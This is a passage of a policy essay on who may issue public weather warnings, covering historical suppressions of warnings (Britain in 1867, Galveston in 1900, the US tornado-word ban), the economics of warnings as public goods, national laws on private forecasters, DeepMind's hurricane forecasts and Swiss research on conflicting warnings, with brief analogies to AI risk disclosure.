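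Storm warnings returned because their users demanded them. Parliament received 28 petitions with 1,744 signatures, and Sykes complained that the public now paid £10,000 a year for a weather service without warnings, while FitzRoy's department had provided them for about £4,300. At the end of May 1867 a large deputation called on the president of the Board of Trade, who told the new committee that it would lose its grant unless it took on storm warnings. Hansard records that the committee was still refusing in June and offered instead to post a daily weather report to any place that asked, though it would reach fishermen a day late.

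The committee gave way in stages. From 28 December 1867 it telegraphed ports when a storm was already blowing somewhere on the coast. A sailor who saw the signal drum go up had to walk to the telegraph office, read the message and judge where the storm was heading. Predictions returned only in March 1874, after an international congress in Vienna had encouraged them. Thirteen years later the office's director, Robert Scott, wrote that its principles of forecasting were mainly FitzRoy's. Burton suspects that the gap in warnings in 1867 cost lives at sea, but admits that one year's wrecks are a very small sample.

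### From the US Army to the Weather Bureau

The United States gave the job of issuing weather warnings to its army. In February 1870 Congress authorised the Secretary of War to create a national weather service, and by November the Army Signal Service had opened a "Division of Telegrams and Reports for the Benefit of Commerce", according to History News Network. The name suggests that Congress wanted to help trade as well as protect sailors.

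Under military control, the weather service faced an embezzlement scandal in 1881, an unfavourable verdict from a congressional commission and constant complaints about the accuracy of its forecasts, according to *Hurricanes, Crops, and Capital* (Pietruska, 2016). In 1890 Congress created a civilian Weather Bureau to replace the Army's service, and the Bureau took over the following year. The Bureau issued its forecasts from Washington. In 1900 only the central office could issue a storm warning, and local officials could do little more than report their own weather and wait, according to American Heritage's *Galveston, September 8, 1900*.

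### Galveston and the Cuban forecasts

In 1898, during the war with Spain, the Weather Bureau expanded into the Caribbean to protect American warships from hurricanes. Pietruska writes that within a year it was also collecting climate and crop information for American investors. Cuba already had expert hurricane forecasters. The Jesuit observatory at Belen College in Havana had recorded the weather daily since 1859, and Father Benito Viñes, its director from 1870 to 1893, had studied how hurricanes circulate and move. The Weather Bureau published his last study in 1898.

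Officials in Washington nonetheless treated his successors as a nuisance. Pietruska argues that these officials considered the region racially and culturally inferior even while they depended on Cuban expertise. According to Erik Larson's *Isaac's Storm* (1999), quoted in Econlib's *Lessons from Isaac's Storm* (2022), the Bureau's chief, Willis Moore, banned Cuban weather telegrams and stopped his own Havana office from sending storm reports straight to New Orleans. He could do this because the United States then governed Cuba. On 28 August 1900 he asked the president of Western Union, the telegraph company, for help against independent observatories, complaining that they were issuing hurricane warnings "to the detriment of commerce and the embarrassment of the Government service".

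Moore had some reason to worry about commerce. A false hurricane warning keeps ships in port and stops work on the docks, and if two offices disagree, a captain may believe neither. Moore was also campaigning against private long-range forecasters at home. But his other reason was to protect the Bureau's reputation, and a rival warning embarrasses an official forecaster most when it proves right.

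Eleven days after that letter, a hurricane destroyed much of Galveston, a low-lying island city in Texas, and killed at least 6,000 people there. The storm had crossed Cuba earlier that week. The Bureau expected it to travel up the Atlantic coast, while the forecasters at Belen recognised that it was moving into the Gulf of Mexico, according to Origins' *Galveston 1900*. According to HistoryNet, they also predicted that it would hit the Texas coast. The Bureau changed its forecast around midday on Friday, 7 September, the day before the storm struck, but still warned only of a moderate storm.

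The ban was at most part of the reason so many people died. Forecasters did not yet understand storm surge, the rise in the sea that caused many of the deaths, and no ship in the Gulf could report by wireless. Many people in Galveston thought hurricanes could not hurt the island, partly because Isaac Cline, the Bureau's official there, had told them so. Cline timed the swells on the beach on Friday and felt uneasy, but he did not recognise the danger until mid-afternoon on Saturday, after the storm had cut the telegraph lines. A telegram from Havana, which Moore had made hard to send, might have changed nobody's mind, but it would have given Cline, the city's ship captains and its newspapers a reason to question Washington's forecast while the trains were still running.

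The Bureau improved afterwards mainly by learning more. Cline, whose wife died in the storm, later showed that the surge was more dangerous than the wind, and Origins credits research like his with making later evacuation orders more accurate. Better science made the official forecast less likely to be wrong, but it didn't help outsiders who disagreed with the forecast.

### The word "tornado"

Moore was trying to keep other people's warnings out, but the American weather service also kept the word "tornado" out of its own for about half a century. In the 1880s John Finley, a sergeant in the Army Signal Corps, organised more than 2,000 volunteers to report tornadoes, and in 1884 and 1885 he used their records to issue 57 experimental alerts. Scholars still argue over how accurate they were. According to *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999), the Signal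 Corps banned the word from its forecasts after 1886, so the public saw no more of Finley's predictions. The chief signal officer thought that the fear a prediction caused "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself".

The Weather Bureau kept the ban on the word "tornado" in forecasts. Its forecast on the morning of 27 May 1896 mentioned "destructive local storms", and later that day a tornado killed people in St. Louis. One Bureau official in Oklahoma complained that residents were running to caves and cellars at every thunderstorm, and claimed that the damp in the shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes in history. The Bureau also had a better reason for the ban, which was that tornadoes strike small areas and its forecasters knew too little about the upper air to predict where.

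That argument weakened as weather balloons improved the science, and Corfidi writes that the Bureau lifted the ban in 1938. Its forecasters still hardly ever mentioned tornadoes during the 1940s. They thought the public did not understand what such a forecast meant, and they had some evidence, because rumours of tornadoes had put several communities into a near panic. But people who never receive an official forecast have nothing better to check a rumour against.

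The practice changed because the Air Force had a use for tornado forecasts. On 20 March 1948 a tornado hit Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning and did more than $10 million of damage. The commanding general ordered two weather officers, Major Ernest Fawbush and Captain Robert Miller, to find out whether they could predict such storms. Five days later they saw similar weather developing and forecast a tornado at the base. One hit that evening and did $6 million of damage, but nobody was hurt, partly because the base had prepared. For two tornadoes to hit one airfield within a week was an extraordinary coincidence. Miller had expected to lose his job and had wondered whether he could find work as an elevator operator, according to Atlas Obscura's *Until 1950, U.S. Weathermen Were Forbidden From Talking About Tornados*.

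The headline's date is wrong if Corfidi is right about 1938, but it reflects what many of the Bureau's own staff seem to have believed. In July 1950 the Bureau's chief, Francis Reichelderfer (1950), in *Statements Concerning Tornado Forecasting*, told every main station to stop giving reporters answers such as "We are not permitted to issue tornado forecasts." He wrote that there was no order against such forecasts, that the Bureau had a responsibility to warn the public of destructive local storms whenever it could, and that forecasters with a sound basis for predicting a tornado should do so. He also asked for a "good probability of verification", which made it easy for a nervous forecaster to say nothing.

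The Bureau began issuing regular tornado forecasts two years later, after another embarrassment. The Air Force had opened a warning centre at Tinker under Fawbush and Miller in 1951 and often shared its forecasts. In March 1952, after tornadoes struck Alabama, Arkansas and Georgia, people learned that military bases had received warnings that the public had not. The Air Force responded by forbidding its staff to release the forecasts, which drew more attention to them. Under pressure from the press and Congress, Reichelderfer set up a civilian unit the same month.

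Its first public bulletin, on 17 March, named an area where no tornado appeared. The second, on 21 March, covered part of an outbreak of more than two dozen tornadoes that killed 204 people. The forecasters missed north-east Arkansas but predicted most of the rest well. Corfidi blames some of the deaths on poor communication and planning.

### A duty to warn and the power to silence

The strongest evidence for giving a public body a duty to warn comes from Britain in 1867. The Royal Society's committee had the money, the stations and the telegraph reports, but it had no obligation to issue warnings and chose not to. A private forecaster could legally have issued them but would have needed the committee's readings. The committee changed its mind only when its grant was threatened. A clear duty to warn would have spared the fishing ports a year of petitioning.

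Almost all national weather services now accept a duty to warn the public. In Luther, Andrioli and colleagues' *Contributing to Building a Weather-ready, Resilient and Sustainable Society* (2019), staff of the World Meteorological Organization describe warnings as part of the core business of the services of its 192 members, and hold that governments have a legal and ethical obligation to issue them. They observe that formal and informal warning systems operate together for most threats, and do not take the obligation to mean that others should stay silent.

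Few of these failures depended on an exclusive right to warn. Moore came closest to having one, through the telegraph lines of an occupied country. The Royal Society's committee only had to hold the observations, and the Signal Corps only had to tell its own forecasters which word to avoid. A law that lets everyone publish therefore offers limited protection if one body controls the evidence or the means of sending it. If a single AI agency were the only one to receive developers' test results, it would be in much the same position as the committee of 1867.

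We can't estimate how often official sources fail from three episodes, because historians write about the failures and pass over the thousands of warnings that went out on time. But the episodes do suggest that correcting a failure takes people who know better warnings are possible and have political support. British fishermen had used FitzRoy's signals for almost six years, knew what they had lost, and could complain to members of Parliament. In 1952 the Air Force's forecasts showed that the Weather Bureau could do more, and Congress was paying attention. The Cuban forecasters in 1900 were at least as well informed as either group, but they lived under American military rule and had nobody in Congress to speak for them.

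## Where public weather forecasting ends and private forecasting begins

Governments that accepted a duty to warn the public of dangerous weather still had to decide which other forecasts to give away and which to leave to companies. A ship's captain who needs a gale warning also wants tomorrow's forecast, and a railway wants a forecast for its own track. Companies now sell all of these, including storm warnings, so governments have also had to decide whether to let companies warn the public at all. Governments usually start from the premise that warnings are a public good, which markets undersupply.

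### What makes a warning a public good

Economists define a public good as non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning people who haven't paid are hard to exclude. A flood siren is both, since another household can hear it at no extra cost and it can't be sounded only for subscribers. A subscription weather app is also non-rival, but the company can exclude people who don't pay.

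A company can earn money from warnings if it can withhold them from people who don't pay, but then some people miss warnings that would have cost nothing extra to send them. Suppose that warning a town of 10,000 households costs $100,000 a year, however many of them receive the messages. Half the households would pay up to $30 a year and the other half up to $10, so the warnings are worth $200,000 to the town, twice what they cost. A company that could only sound a siren might collect nothing, because each household could wait for its neighbours to pay. A company that sells warnings through an app does best by charging $30, which brings in $150,000 from half the town but leaves the other 5,000 households without warnings. Charging $10 would reach every household but only just cover the company's costs.

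In March 2015, the National Weather Service failed to spot a short-lived tornado in Moore, Oklahoma, in time. AccuWeather, a private forecaster, had alerted its corporate clients in the town twelve minutes before the tornado struck, and afterwards announced this with some pride. In *The Fifth Risk* (2018), Michael Lewis objects that only paying customers got the alert. AccuWeather could fairly reply that without its paying customers, nobody would have had twelve minutes' notice.

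Markets can fund services that are hard to charge for. Economists used the lighthouse as their standard example of a public good until Ronald Coase pointed out in 1974 that private owners had run lighthouses in England, funded by tolls that ships paid in port. His critics answered that the owners needed the Crown's authority to collect the tolls. Television stations and phone apps offer free forecasts funded by advertising. But advertising is less suited to funding flood warnings, because advertisers pay for an audience that comes back every day and a household may need a flood warning only once in twenty years.

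The premise is strongest for observations. Companies can sell readings from their own instruments, and some do, so observations can be excludable. But a forecaster needs readings from far beyond the customer's town, often from other countries. WMO's *Revised Guidelines for Public-private engagement* (2024), a draft prepared for its Executive Council, notes that no country could provide even basic forecasts without a constant supply of foreign data. Each government pays for its own stations, and the benefit comes only if enough governments do so and share the results.

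Companies have less reason to share their observations. Kai Öistämö, who heads the Finnish instrument maker Vaisala, said that firms were unlikely to publish theirs without restriction because they collect them for specific business purposes, according to WMO's *Report of the Third High-Level Session* (2023). Some companies do share, such as Netatmo, which puts readings from its home weather stations on a free map. Norway's weather service uses these readings and has cut its large temperature errors by a factor of three, according to Kimura (2023) in *Public-Private Engagement (PPE) in Weather, Climate and Water Services*.

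A forecast tailored to a railway or a farm fails both parts of the definition of a public good. The railway wants to know whether the wind on one viaduct will exceed the speed at which it must stop trains, which is of little use to anyone else. The forecaster can send the forecast to the railway alone, and preparing it leaves less time for other customers. Charging the railway is fair and efficient, because the railway can compare the price with the cost of stopping a train.

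Japan's weather law follows this division closely. In the Japanese Law Translation version, the Japan Meteorological Agency "must" issue forecasts and warnings for general use and for ships and aircraft, but only "may" do so for railways, electricity companies and other special industries. Naoyuki Hasegawa, then the Agency's head, told the WMO session in 2022 that the Agency sells no commercial services because it regulates the companies that do.

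The ordinary daily forecast is harder to classify as a public or private responsibility. It is non-rival, and many people value it, but advertising pays for it quite well. Most disputes between public and private forecasters have been about services like this.

A finding that a popular AI model can help intruders get into water systems is like a storm warning, because it is as useful to the thousandth water company as to the first. A security firm's audit of one bank's chatbot is like the railway's forecast. Governments own most of the important weather instruments and companies build on their data, whereas AI companies hold most of the evidence about AI threats and governments have to ask them for it.

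### The American argument over the boundary

In January 1991 the US National Weather Service published a policy on its relations with private industry. The agency described itself as the single official voice for warnings of life-threatening weather. It also promised not to compete with companies in any service they provided or could provide, unless a law required it to.

The second promise was almost impossible to keep, because a company could provide nearly any forecast. It also dated from a time when most people got the Service's forecasts through broadcasters and newspapers. By 2000 anyone could read them on the Service's website, and companies complained that they had to compete with free forecasts.

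The Service asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the matter. The Council's panel concluded in *Fair Weather* (2003) that no fixed line would last, since new technology keeps changing what each side can do. It recommended replacing the 1991 policy with a procedure for deciding about each new product, in consultation with companies and universities. The panel still wanted the Service to issue forecasts as well as warnings, and to publish all its data. The Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), adopted a partnership policy along these lines in December 2004 and dropped the promise not to compete.

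Some companies regarded this as a defeat. In April 2005 Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania, where AccuWeather is based, introduced a bill to ban the Service by law from competing with private companies. AccuWeather supported the bill, and its executives had given money to Santorum. The Service would have kept issuing severe weather forecasts and warnings, but it could not have offered other products that the private sector provided or could provide. It would have released its raw data through portals designed for commercial users.

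Santorum's best argument was that a public agency with a limited budget should concentrate on warnings and leave everyday forecasts to companies, which will not invest in better ones if the government gives away a competing product. His opponents answered that taxpayers had already paid for the everyday forecast. The Service's staff have to work out tomorrow's weather anyway to know whether to warn about it, so withholding the forecast from the public would save almost nothing and make people pay twice. The opponents' argument is hard to answer, and it applies to any non-rival product that a warning service creates in the course of producing a warning.

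The bill attracted no co-sponsors and died in committee. In 2017 President Trump nominated AccuWeather's chief executive, Barry Myers, to run NOAA, but the Senate never confirmed him and he withdrew in 2019.

The next dispute began in October 2012, when The Weather Channel, a private broadcaster, announced that it would name winter storms, as official forecasters name hurricanes. It argued that a name makes a storm easier to follow and talk about, particularly on social media. The Weather Service told its forecasters not to use the names, explaining that a winter storm affects places differently and may weaken and re-form, which makes it hard to say where one storm ends and another begins. AccuWeather, the Service's opponent in 2005, sided with it this time and accused the channel of confusing publicity with public safety. The channel kept naming storms, which no law prevented. The British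 and Irish weather services started naming storms themselves in 2015, so the idea had some merit, although a name probably helps more when rival forecasters share it.

In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, published *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy book of its Project 2025. In his chapter, Thomas Gilman proposed breaking up NOAA and wrote that the Weather Service "should fully commercialize its forecasting operations". He reasoned that Americans already get their forecasts from companies, that studies had found those forecasts more reliable, and that the Service should concentrate on gathering data. Having the Service gather data is consistent with the economics, but Gilman did not explain who would warn people in places where no company expects to make money. AccuWeather's chief executive, Steven Smith, publicly rejected full commercialisation. His company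 depends on the Service's data and models, and may not have wanted the job of warning everyone for free.

The Trump administration that took office in 2025 cut the Service's staff but did not hand forecasting to companies. The Service lost more than 500 employees in the first half of the year through dismissals and early retirements. Some offices launched fewer weather balloons, and several could no longer staff the night shift. In May, five former directors of the Service wrote in an open letter that they feared understaffed offices would lead to needless deaths. In August the administration allowed the Service to hire up to 450 people. Congress later rejected most of the deeper cuts the White House wanted to make to NOAA's 2026 budget.

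The two sides have agreed on more than these quarrels suggest. The government pays for most observations and gives them away, and companies sell tailored services based on them. Anyone may publish a forecast or a warning under their own name. Neither Santorum's bill nor Gilman's chapter proposed to stop private warnings, and the bill expressly left official warnings with the government. The two sides still disagree about how much everyday forecasting the public should get for free, and no American law or policy has settled that question for long.

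### Which countries forbid private warnings

In the United States, the law protects only the official label, by making it a crime to counterfeit a government forecast. Several countries go much further. Most of the table below comes from the legal extracts in WMO's draft guidelines.

| Country | Who may warn the public about severe weather | Related rules |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Only the Japan Meteorological Agency, with exceptions by Cabinet Order | Private forecasters need a licence |
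| South Africa | Only the South African Weather Service | Spreading a warning that one should know to be false is a crime |
| Tanzania | Only the Tanzania Meteorological Authority, unless it gives permission | The ban also covers ordinary forecasts; the media must carry severe warnings promptly |
| Vanuatu | Only the Director of the weather department | The Director also decides when to lift a warning |
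| Indonesia | Only the state agency, unless another law provides otherwise | Crews on ships, aircraft and oil platforms must tell others about extreme events they identify |
| United States | Anyone | Passing off a forecast as the government's is a crime |
| Germany | Anyone; the German Weather Service has a duty to warn | Anyone who passes on an official warning must credit it |
| Switzerland | Anyone; MeteoSwiss, the national service, has a duty to warn | Broadcasters must carry the most serious official warnings |

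Indonesia sensibly requires a captain who runs into an unexpectedly violent storm to tell others immediately as well as report it to the agency. This weakens the agency's monopoly. The legislature evidently thought that waiting for the official source could cost lives.

**Japan** lets licensed companies issue forecasts, but Article 23 of the Meteorological Service Act reserves warnings for the Japan Meteorological Agency. A company may predict 300 millimetres of rain in a valley tomorrow. If it adds that a serious disaster may follow, that counts as a warning under the law. WMO quotes Hasegawa's explanation that the ban exists to make the Agency "the single authoritative voice". One exception lets a mayor warn of a tsunami when the town cannot receive the Agency's messages in time.

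Licensed companies must employ certified forecasters to predict the weather, and must try to pass the Agency's warnings on to their customers. The law is stricter about floods, landslides, tsunamis, storm surges and volcanic eruptions. A company may sell forecasts of these only to people it has told about the service's limitations, and must take steps to keep the forecasts from reaching anyone else. Until a recent reform, private firms could not forecast such disasters, according to PreventionWeb's *Japan revises laws to allow private firms to forecast disasters*.

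The rule about explanations protects people from misreading a forecast they don't understand, but it also legally restricts who can receive the forecast. If a company foresees a flood that the Agency has missed, it is allowed to warn the factory that pays for its service but not the families next door. The statute requires the same exclusion that resulted from a company's business model in Moore.

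The internet has made the system harder to enforce. The Japan Weather Association explains that, under changes that took effect on 29 May 2026, a foreign forecaster seeking a licence must appoint a representative in Japan, and the authorities may publish the names of unlicensed providers. The Agency's *Guidelines on Application of the Meteorological Service Act to Foreign Corporations* (2026) lists signs that a foreign service is aimed at Japan, such as using Japanese, accepting yen, or pre-installing a forecasting app on phones sold there. The rules probably don't cover someone who simply reads a foreign website in English, so a country can control who serves its market without controlling every forecast its people see.

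South Africa's weather law already allowed only the Weather Service to issue severe weather warnings, but it set no penalty for anyone else who did so, according to an explanation of the amending bill on the People's Assembly website. Under an early version of the bill, issuing anything that could pass for a severe weather warning without the Service's written permission could have brought a fine of R10 million or ten years in prison, according to Politicsweb's *Weather Service Act Amendment*, which called the proposal draconian.

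The political scientist Lieberman (2012), in *Punishment… for unauthorized weather forecasts!*, accepted that false alarms harm the public but objected to the bill as one more attempt by the South African state to control information. Both points have some merit. Ten years in prison would have deterred hoaxers, but also a farmer posting a video of a river about to burst its banks.

After Parliament changed the bill, the South African government's *South African Weather Service Amendment Act* (2013) formally kept the Service's exclusive right but moved the heavy penalties from unauthorised warnings to those the sender knows, or ought to know, are false or misleading. A first conviction can bring a fine of up to R5 million or five years in prison, according to the People's Assembly. The Act also makes it a crime to deceive people by using the Service's branding or something close to it, as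 Lawful Living notes. The false-warning offence may be narrower than it looks, because the amended bill defined a "severe weather warning" as an alert issued by the Weather Service, according to the South African government (2013). Read literally, the offence covers misuse of official alerts but not a private forecaster's own alerts.

WMO's draft offers other governments model clauses for both approaches. One would prohibit anyone from publishing a warning without the national service's permission, and another would punish only misleading warnings. The second would do much less harm, because it would punish hoaxers but not a private forecaster who warns in good faith and turns out to be right.

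**Germany** takes the opposite approach to Japan. The German Weather Service (DWD) is legally required to issue official warnings, and private companies may issue their own. The main legal dispute there was over how much the state could give away for free. In 2015 the DWD released WarnWetter, a free phone app without ads that carried ordinary forecasts as well as warnings. WetterOnline, which earns money from its own weather app, sued for unfair competition.

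In March 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the company. The judges held that the law allowed the DWD to warn the public for free but generally required it to charge for other services. They held that this requirement also protected competitors. The DWD could keep a free app for warnings but had to charge for the full version, which cost about two euros.

The ruling draws nearly the same line as Santorum's bill, though it let the DWD keep offering forecasts for a fee. It is better supported by the German statute than by economics. Showing an existing forecast to one more person costs the DWD next to nothing, so even a two-euro fee keeps some people out without saving money. According to WMO, the same statute requires the DWD to release its weather data free of charge. WetterOnline could thus get the state's data for free, while the public had to pay to see the state's rain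 forecasts. The best defence of the ruling is that a large state agency with a free, advertisement-free app might eventually drive out every private competitor, leaving nobody to catch its mistakes.

**Switzerland** gives MeteoSwiss the official duty to issue weather warnings, but the agency also uses private weather stations. In 2009 it divided the country into about 140 warning regions and wanted at least one automatic station in each. Kimura reports that it filled some of the gaps with 50 stations belonging to the company MeteoGroup. Private forecasters may also issue their own warnings, so Swiss researchers have been able to study what happens when warnings disagree.

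No one has compared these groups of countries carefully enough to say which type of law saves more lives. Agnes Kijazi, Tanzania's representative at WMO, told the 2022 session that enforcing the country's law and involving private companies had greatly improved its weather services. But she represented the authority that benefits from the law, and the improvement might have come from money or equipment. Other differences between rich and poor countries would also outweigh the effect of a clause about private warnings. A ban on such warnings may suppress mostly rumours where only the national service has trained forecasters, but it suppresses more knowledge in Japan, which has many capable private forecasters.

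### What the World Meteorological Organization recommends

WMO has become more open to private companies without changing its view of warnings. Its 2019 congress adopted the Geneva Declaration, which welcomed "closer collaboration among public, private and academic sectors". At the 2022 session, Secretary-General Petteri Taalas said that the private sector could play a growing part at every stage from observations to services, but that public safety had to stay with governments, according to WMO.

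According to the 2024 draft, private growth could improve warnings and extend their reach. It could also lead to many competing sources, some without proper quality checks, and erode political support for the public observing networks that everyone relies on. The draft urges governments to give their weather services a legal position that supports "the single authoritative voice". In one place it puts "single" in brackets, possibly because the word had not been fully agreed.

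A weather service can be its country's authoritative voice for warnings without being the only provider of weather information. In 2023, Kimura, who directed WMO's office for relations with private companies, presented a survey of weather services in Asia and the South-West Pacific. All 24 services that answered one question said they were their country's authoritative voice for warnings. Of the 22 that answered a separate question about the law, only four worked under rules that barred everyone else from providing weather information. Seven worked under laws that allowed it on conditions such as a licence, and the other eleven had either no specific law or a permissive one. Some of the seven may still have an exclusive right to issue warnings, as Japan's does.

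WMO has a stake in this question because its members are governments, which usually send the head of their own weather service to represent them. One would expect it to recommend a strong role for national services, and companies to complain about that role. Jim Anderson, who chaired the industry's association, told the 2022 session that firms often faced laws that prohibited their work or had no clear rules to follow, and so invested less. Still, the draft lets each country choose among its model clauses, and it treats a ban on private warnings as one option.

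### When a private AI model beats the official forecast

All these arrangements took shape when governments' forecasts were at least as good as anyone's. That changed for hurricanes in 2025, when Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, released a model that learns from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. DeepMind's engineers had worked closely with scientists at the US National Hurricane Center and at a Colorado State University institute, according to Michigan Public (2025).

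The Center checks its own forecasts after every season. Every six hours it predicts a storm's position and strength at intervals up to five days ahead, and afterwards it measures how far the predictions were from what happened. To allow for seasons with unusually easy or difficult storms, it also calculates skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day track forecast was off by 53 nautical miles (about 100 kilometres) on average. Its skill was 72%, meaning its error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which implies a baseline error of roughly 190 nautical miles.

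By this test the official forecasters had a good year. The Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that Atlantic track errors were below the average of the previous five years at every forecast interval. In the eastern Pacific, track forecasts set accuracy records at every interval from one to five days. These results came after the staff cuts, but accurate hurricane tracks are weak evidence that an understaffed local office can keep up with a tornado outbreak.

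DeepMind's track forecasts for Atlantic storms slightly beat the official ones from 12 hours to three days ahead, but not at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific, they were better from two to five days ahead. DeepMind's forecasts of how strong Atlantic storms would be were about as accurate as the official ones, which beat every model at 12 hours and four days. The comparison leaves out the first storms of the season, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available.

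In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its operations for the first time, so its forecasters could often consult Google DeepMind's prediction before issuing their own. The government's forecasts were therefore not fully independent of Google's. The forecasters seem to have made good use of DeepMind's prediction, but for Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead, they would have been slightly more accurate if they had copied it.

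The gap appears to have widened since. By early September 2026, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the Center's across the Atlantic and Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and cover only part of a season.

Part of the advantage comes from the method, not from private ownership. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund, has an AI model that also beat the official hurricane track forecasts in 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the model was useless for predicting how strong a storm would become. A public body can adopt a better technique, as the Hurricane Center is already doing.

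Even with a better forecast, someone still has to decide which stretch of coast to warn and when. The Center normally issues a hurricane warning 36 hours before dangerous winds are due, and officials use it to decide whether to evacuate. Officials may find a steady forecast more useful for this than a slightly more accurate one that changes every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, for example, which brushed past the Hawaiian island of Kauai in September 2026, DeepMind had the smaller average error, but its predicted track swung back and forth while the official one moved gradually east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

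According to Local 10, the Center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Cangialosi and colleagues confirm that from 2023 to 2025 its long-range Atlantic track forecasts changed less from one issue to the next than those of several older models. The trade is reasonable when an evacuation costs millions, but it also gives the Center a convenient defense when a model repeatedly outperforms it. A user who cares only about where the storm will be, such as a shipping company, might be right to prefer a more accurate forecast, even if it changes more between issues.

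Google publishes its forecasts free on a website that describes them as experimental and refers people to official agencies for warnings. It has no duty to the public to keep doing so, and could start charging or close the site at any time. Better private forecasts therefore don't weaken the case for an official duty to warn, because a private firm, however skilled, isn't obliged to reach people who pay nothing.

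The case for an exclusive official right is weaker when private forecasters are better than the official one. The strongest practical reason for silencing other forecasters was that they knew less and would mostly add mistakes. Silencing a better forecaster deprives the public of better forecasts. Under Tanzania's law, for example, Google would need the national authority's permission to publish its predicted track of a cyclone heading for Dar es Salaam. Japan's law does less harm here because it lets licensed companies publish forecasts of a typhoon's path and reserves only the warning for the national agency.

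Governments could also draw the wrong conclusion and stop paying for the underlying public systems. In *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, the management writer Mukunda argues that AI models do well on familiar weather and badly on extremes they have never seen. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed the strongest tropical cyclones, Categories 3 to 5, from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet. When they gave it the conditions that had preceded Category 5 storms, it always predicted a Category 2.

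The 2025 season was less alarming than that experiment. DeepMind forecast the Atlantic's three Category 5 hurricanes reasonably well. Its track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica, were as good as the official ones or slightly better, according to NOAA. But DeepMind's training data included many earlier storms of that strength, while the experiment concerned storms unlike anything in the records.

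Mukunda's worry about satellites and other instruments is more immediate, because AI models need current observations as much as human forecasters do. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts were more accurate while warnings were in force on the US coast, and they credit the extra observations available then, such as those from aircraft that fly into the storms. The same readings improve the starting data for computer models, so if a government cut those flights because Google's forecasts were better, Google's forecasts would probably become less accurate.

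## What conflicting warnings do to the people who receive them

The case for silencing private forecasters rests largely on the expectation, which WMO shares, that people act better when they receive one consistent message. Researchers in Switzerland and the United States have tested this idea with warnings and forecasts of rain and snow. They found mostly small effects, some of which were the opposite of what WMO would expect.

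### Four ways for warnings to conflict

One day in November 2017, four Swiss forecasters issued different rain warnings for the area around Lake Lugano. MeteoSwiss, the national service, issued a yellow warning for up to 70 millimetres in 24 hours. SRF Meteo, the public broadcaster's weather service, also issued a yellow warning, but for 60 to 100 millimetres. The company Meteonews issued an orange warning, the lowest of its three levels, for 60 to 90 millimetres over 48 hours. Its competitor Meteocentrale issued a purple warning for more than 100 millimetres in 24 hours. In the end, 50 millimetres fell (Weyrich 2020, *To act or not to act*).

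These warnings conflicted because the forecasters expected different amounts of rain and because each used its own levels and colours. Different levels and colours can make warnings conflict even when forecasters agree about the weather. At the time of Weyrich's research, MeteoSwiss would issue an orange warning, the third of its five levels, for a gust of 100 kilometres an hour in the Swiss lowlands. SRF Meteo would issue a dark red warning, the highest of its three levels, for the same gust.

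The Lugano warnings came from different sources at about the same time. A single source can also contradict itself over time, for example by forecasting ten inches of snow on Monday and lowering the forecast to four on Tuesday. These conflicts are usually in content, but a source that redesigns its warning scale can also create one in presentation.

Each sort of conflict needs a different remedy. A shared scale would remove conflicts of presentation without silencing anyone. Much like the Swiss forecasters, AI companies have graded the dangers of their models on their own scales. OpenAI has used "High" and "Critical", while Anthropic has used numbered safety levels. An exclusive right to warn would remove most conflicts between sources inside one country, but the exclusive source would still have to revise its warnings when the evidence changed, and no law can make experts agree about content.

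### The birthday party at Lake Lugano

Weyrich, Anna Scolobig and Anthony Patt based an experiment on the Lugano episode and published it in 2019. In May 2018 they surveyed 1,335 people in German-speaking Switzerland through an online panel. They excluded people who had answered implausibly fast or had imagined themselves at home instead of at the lake, which left 1,195.

Respondents imagined that on a Friday evening they saw two warnings of heavy rain almost at once. They had spent months planning a birthday picnic and barbecue with friends on a lake shore that weekend. The researchers did not say who had issued the warnings. The first warned everyone of very severe rain, on a three-level scale, and the second differed between four groups of respondents. People then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they would cancel the party and that they would look for more information.

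| Second warning, compared with the first | Would cancel | Would look for more information | Relied on both warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 3.88 | 3.20 | 79.2% |
| Same rain, but five levels and other colours | 3.70 | 3.46 | 56.2% |
| Less rain, same levels and colours | 3.78 | 3.39 | 62.0% |
| Less rain, five levels and other colours | 3.56 | 3.63 | 50.5% |

People whose warnings conflicted in both ways were less ready to cancel and more eager to look for more information than people whose warnings matched. Average readiness to cancel fell from 3.88 to 3.56, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers varied). The average respondent in every group still leaned towards cancelling.

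A difference in colours and levels alone lowered the intention to cancel by more than chance would easily explain, while a difference in severity alone did not. But the averages of these two groups differ by only 0.08, which could easily be chance, so the results don't show that colours matter more than content. Combining the groups gives a better comparison. People who saw two warnings on the same scale averaged about 3.83, and people who saw two different scales averaged about 3.63, a difference that Weyrich found significant. When the groups are combined by content instead, the averages are about 3.79 when the forecasts agreed and 3.67 when they did not. Mismatched scales therefore do some harm, and mismatched content may do a little.

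Part of the fall in the experiment may be a sensible reaction to milder news rather than a result of confusion, because someone who reads "very severe" twice has better reason to cancel a barbecue than someone who reads it once and then reads a milder forecast. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed another group whose warnings agreed on a middling amount of rain. This problem doesn't arise for the people who saw the same rainfall on two scales, so their answers are the survey's clearest evidence that conflict itself puts people off, although the longer scale may have made the rain look milder.

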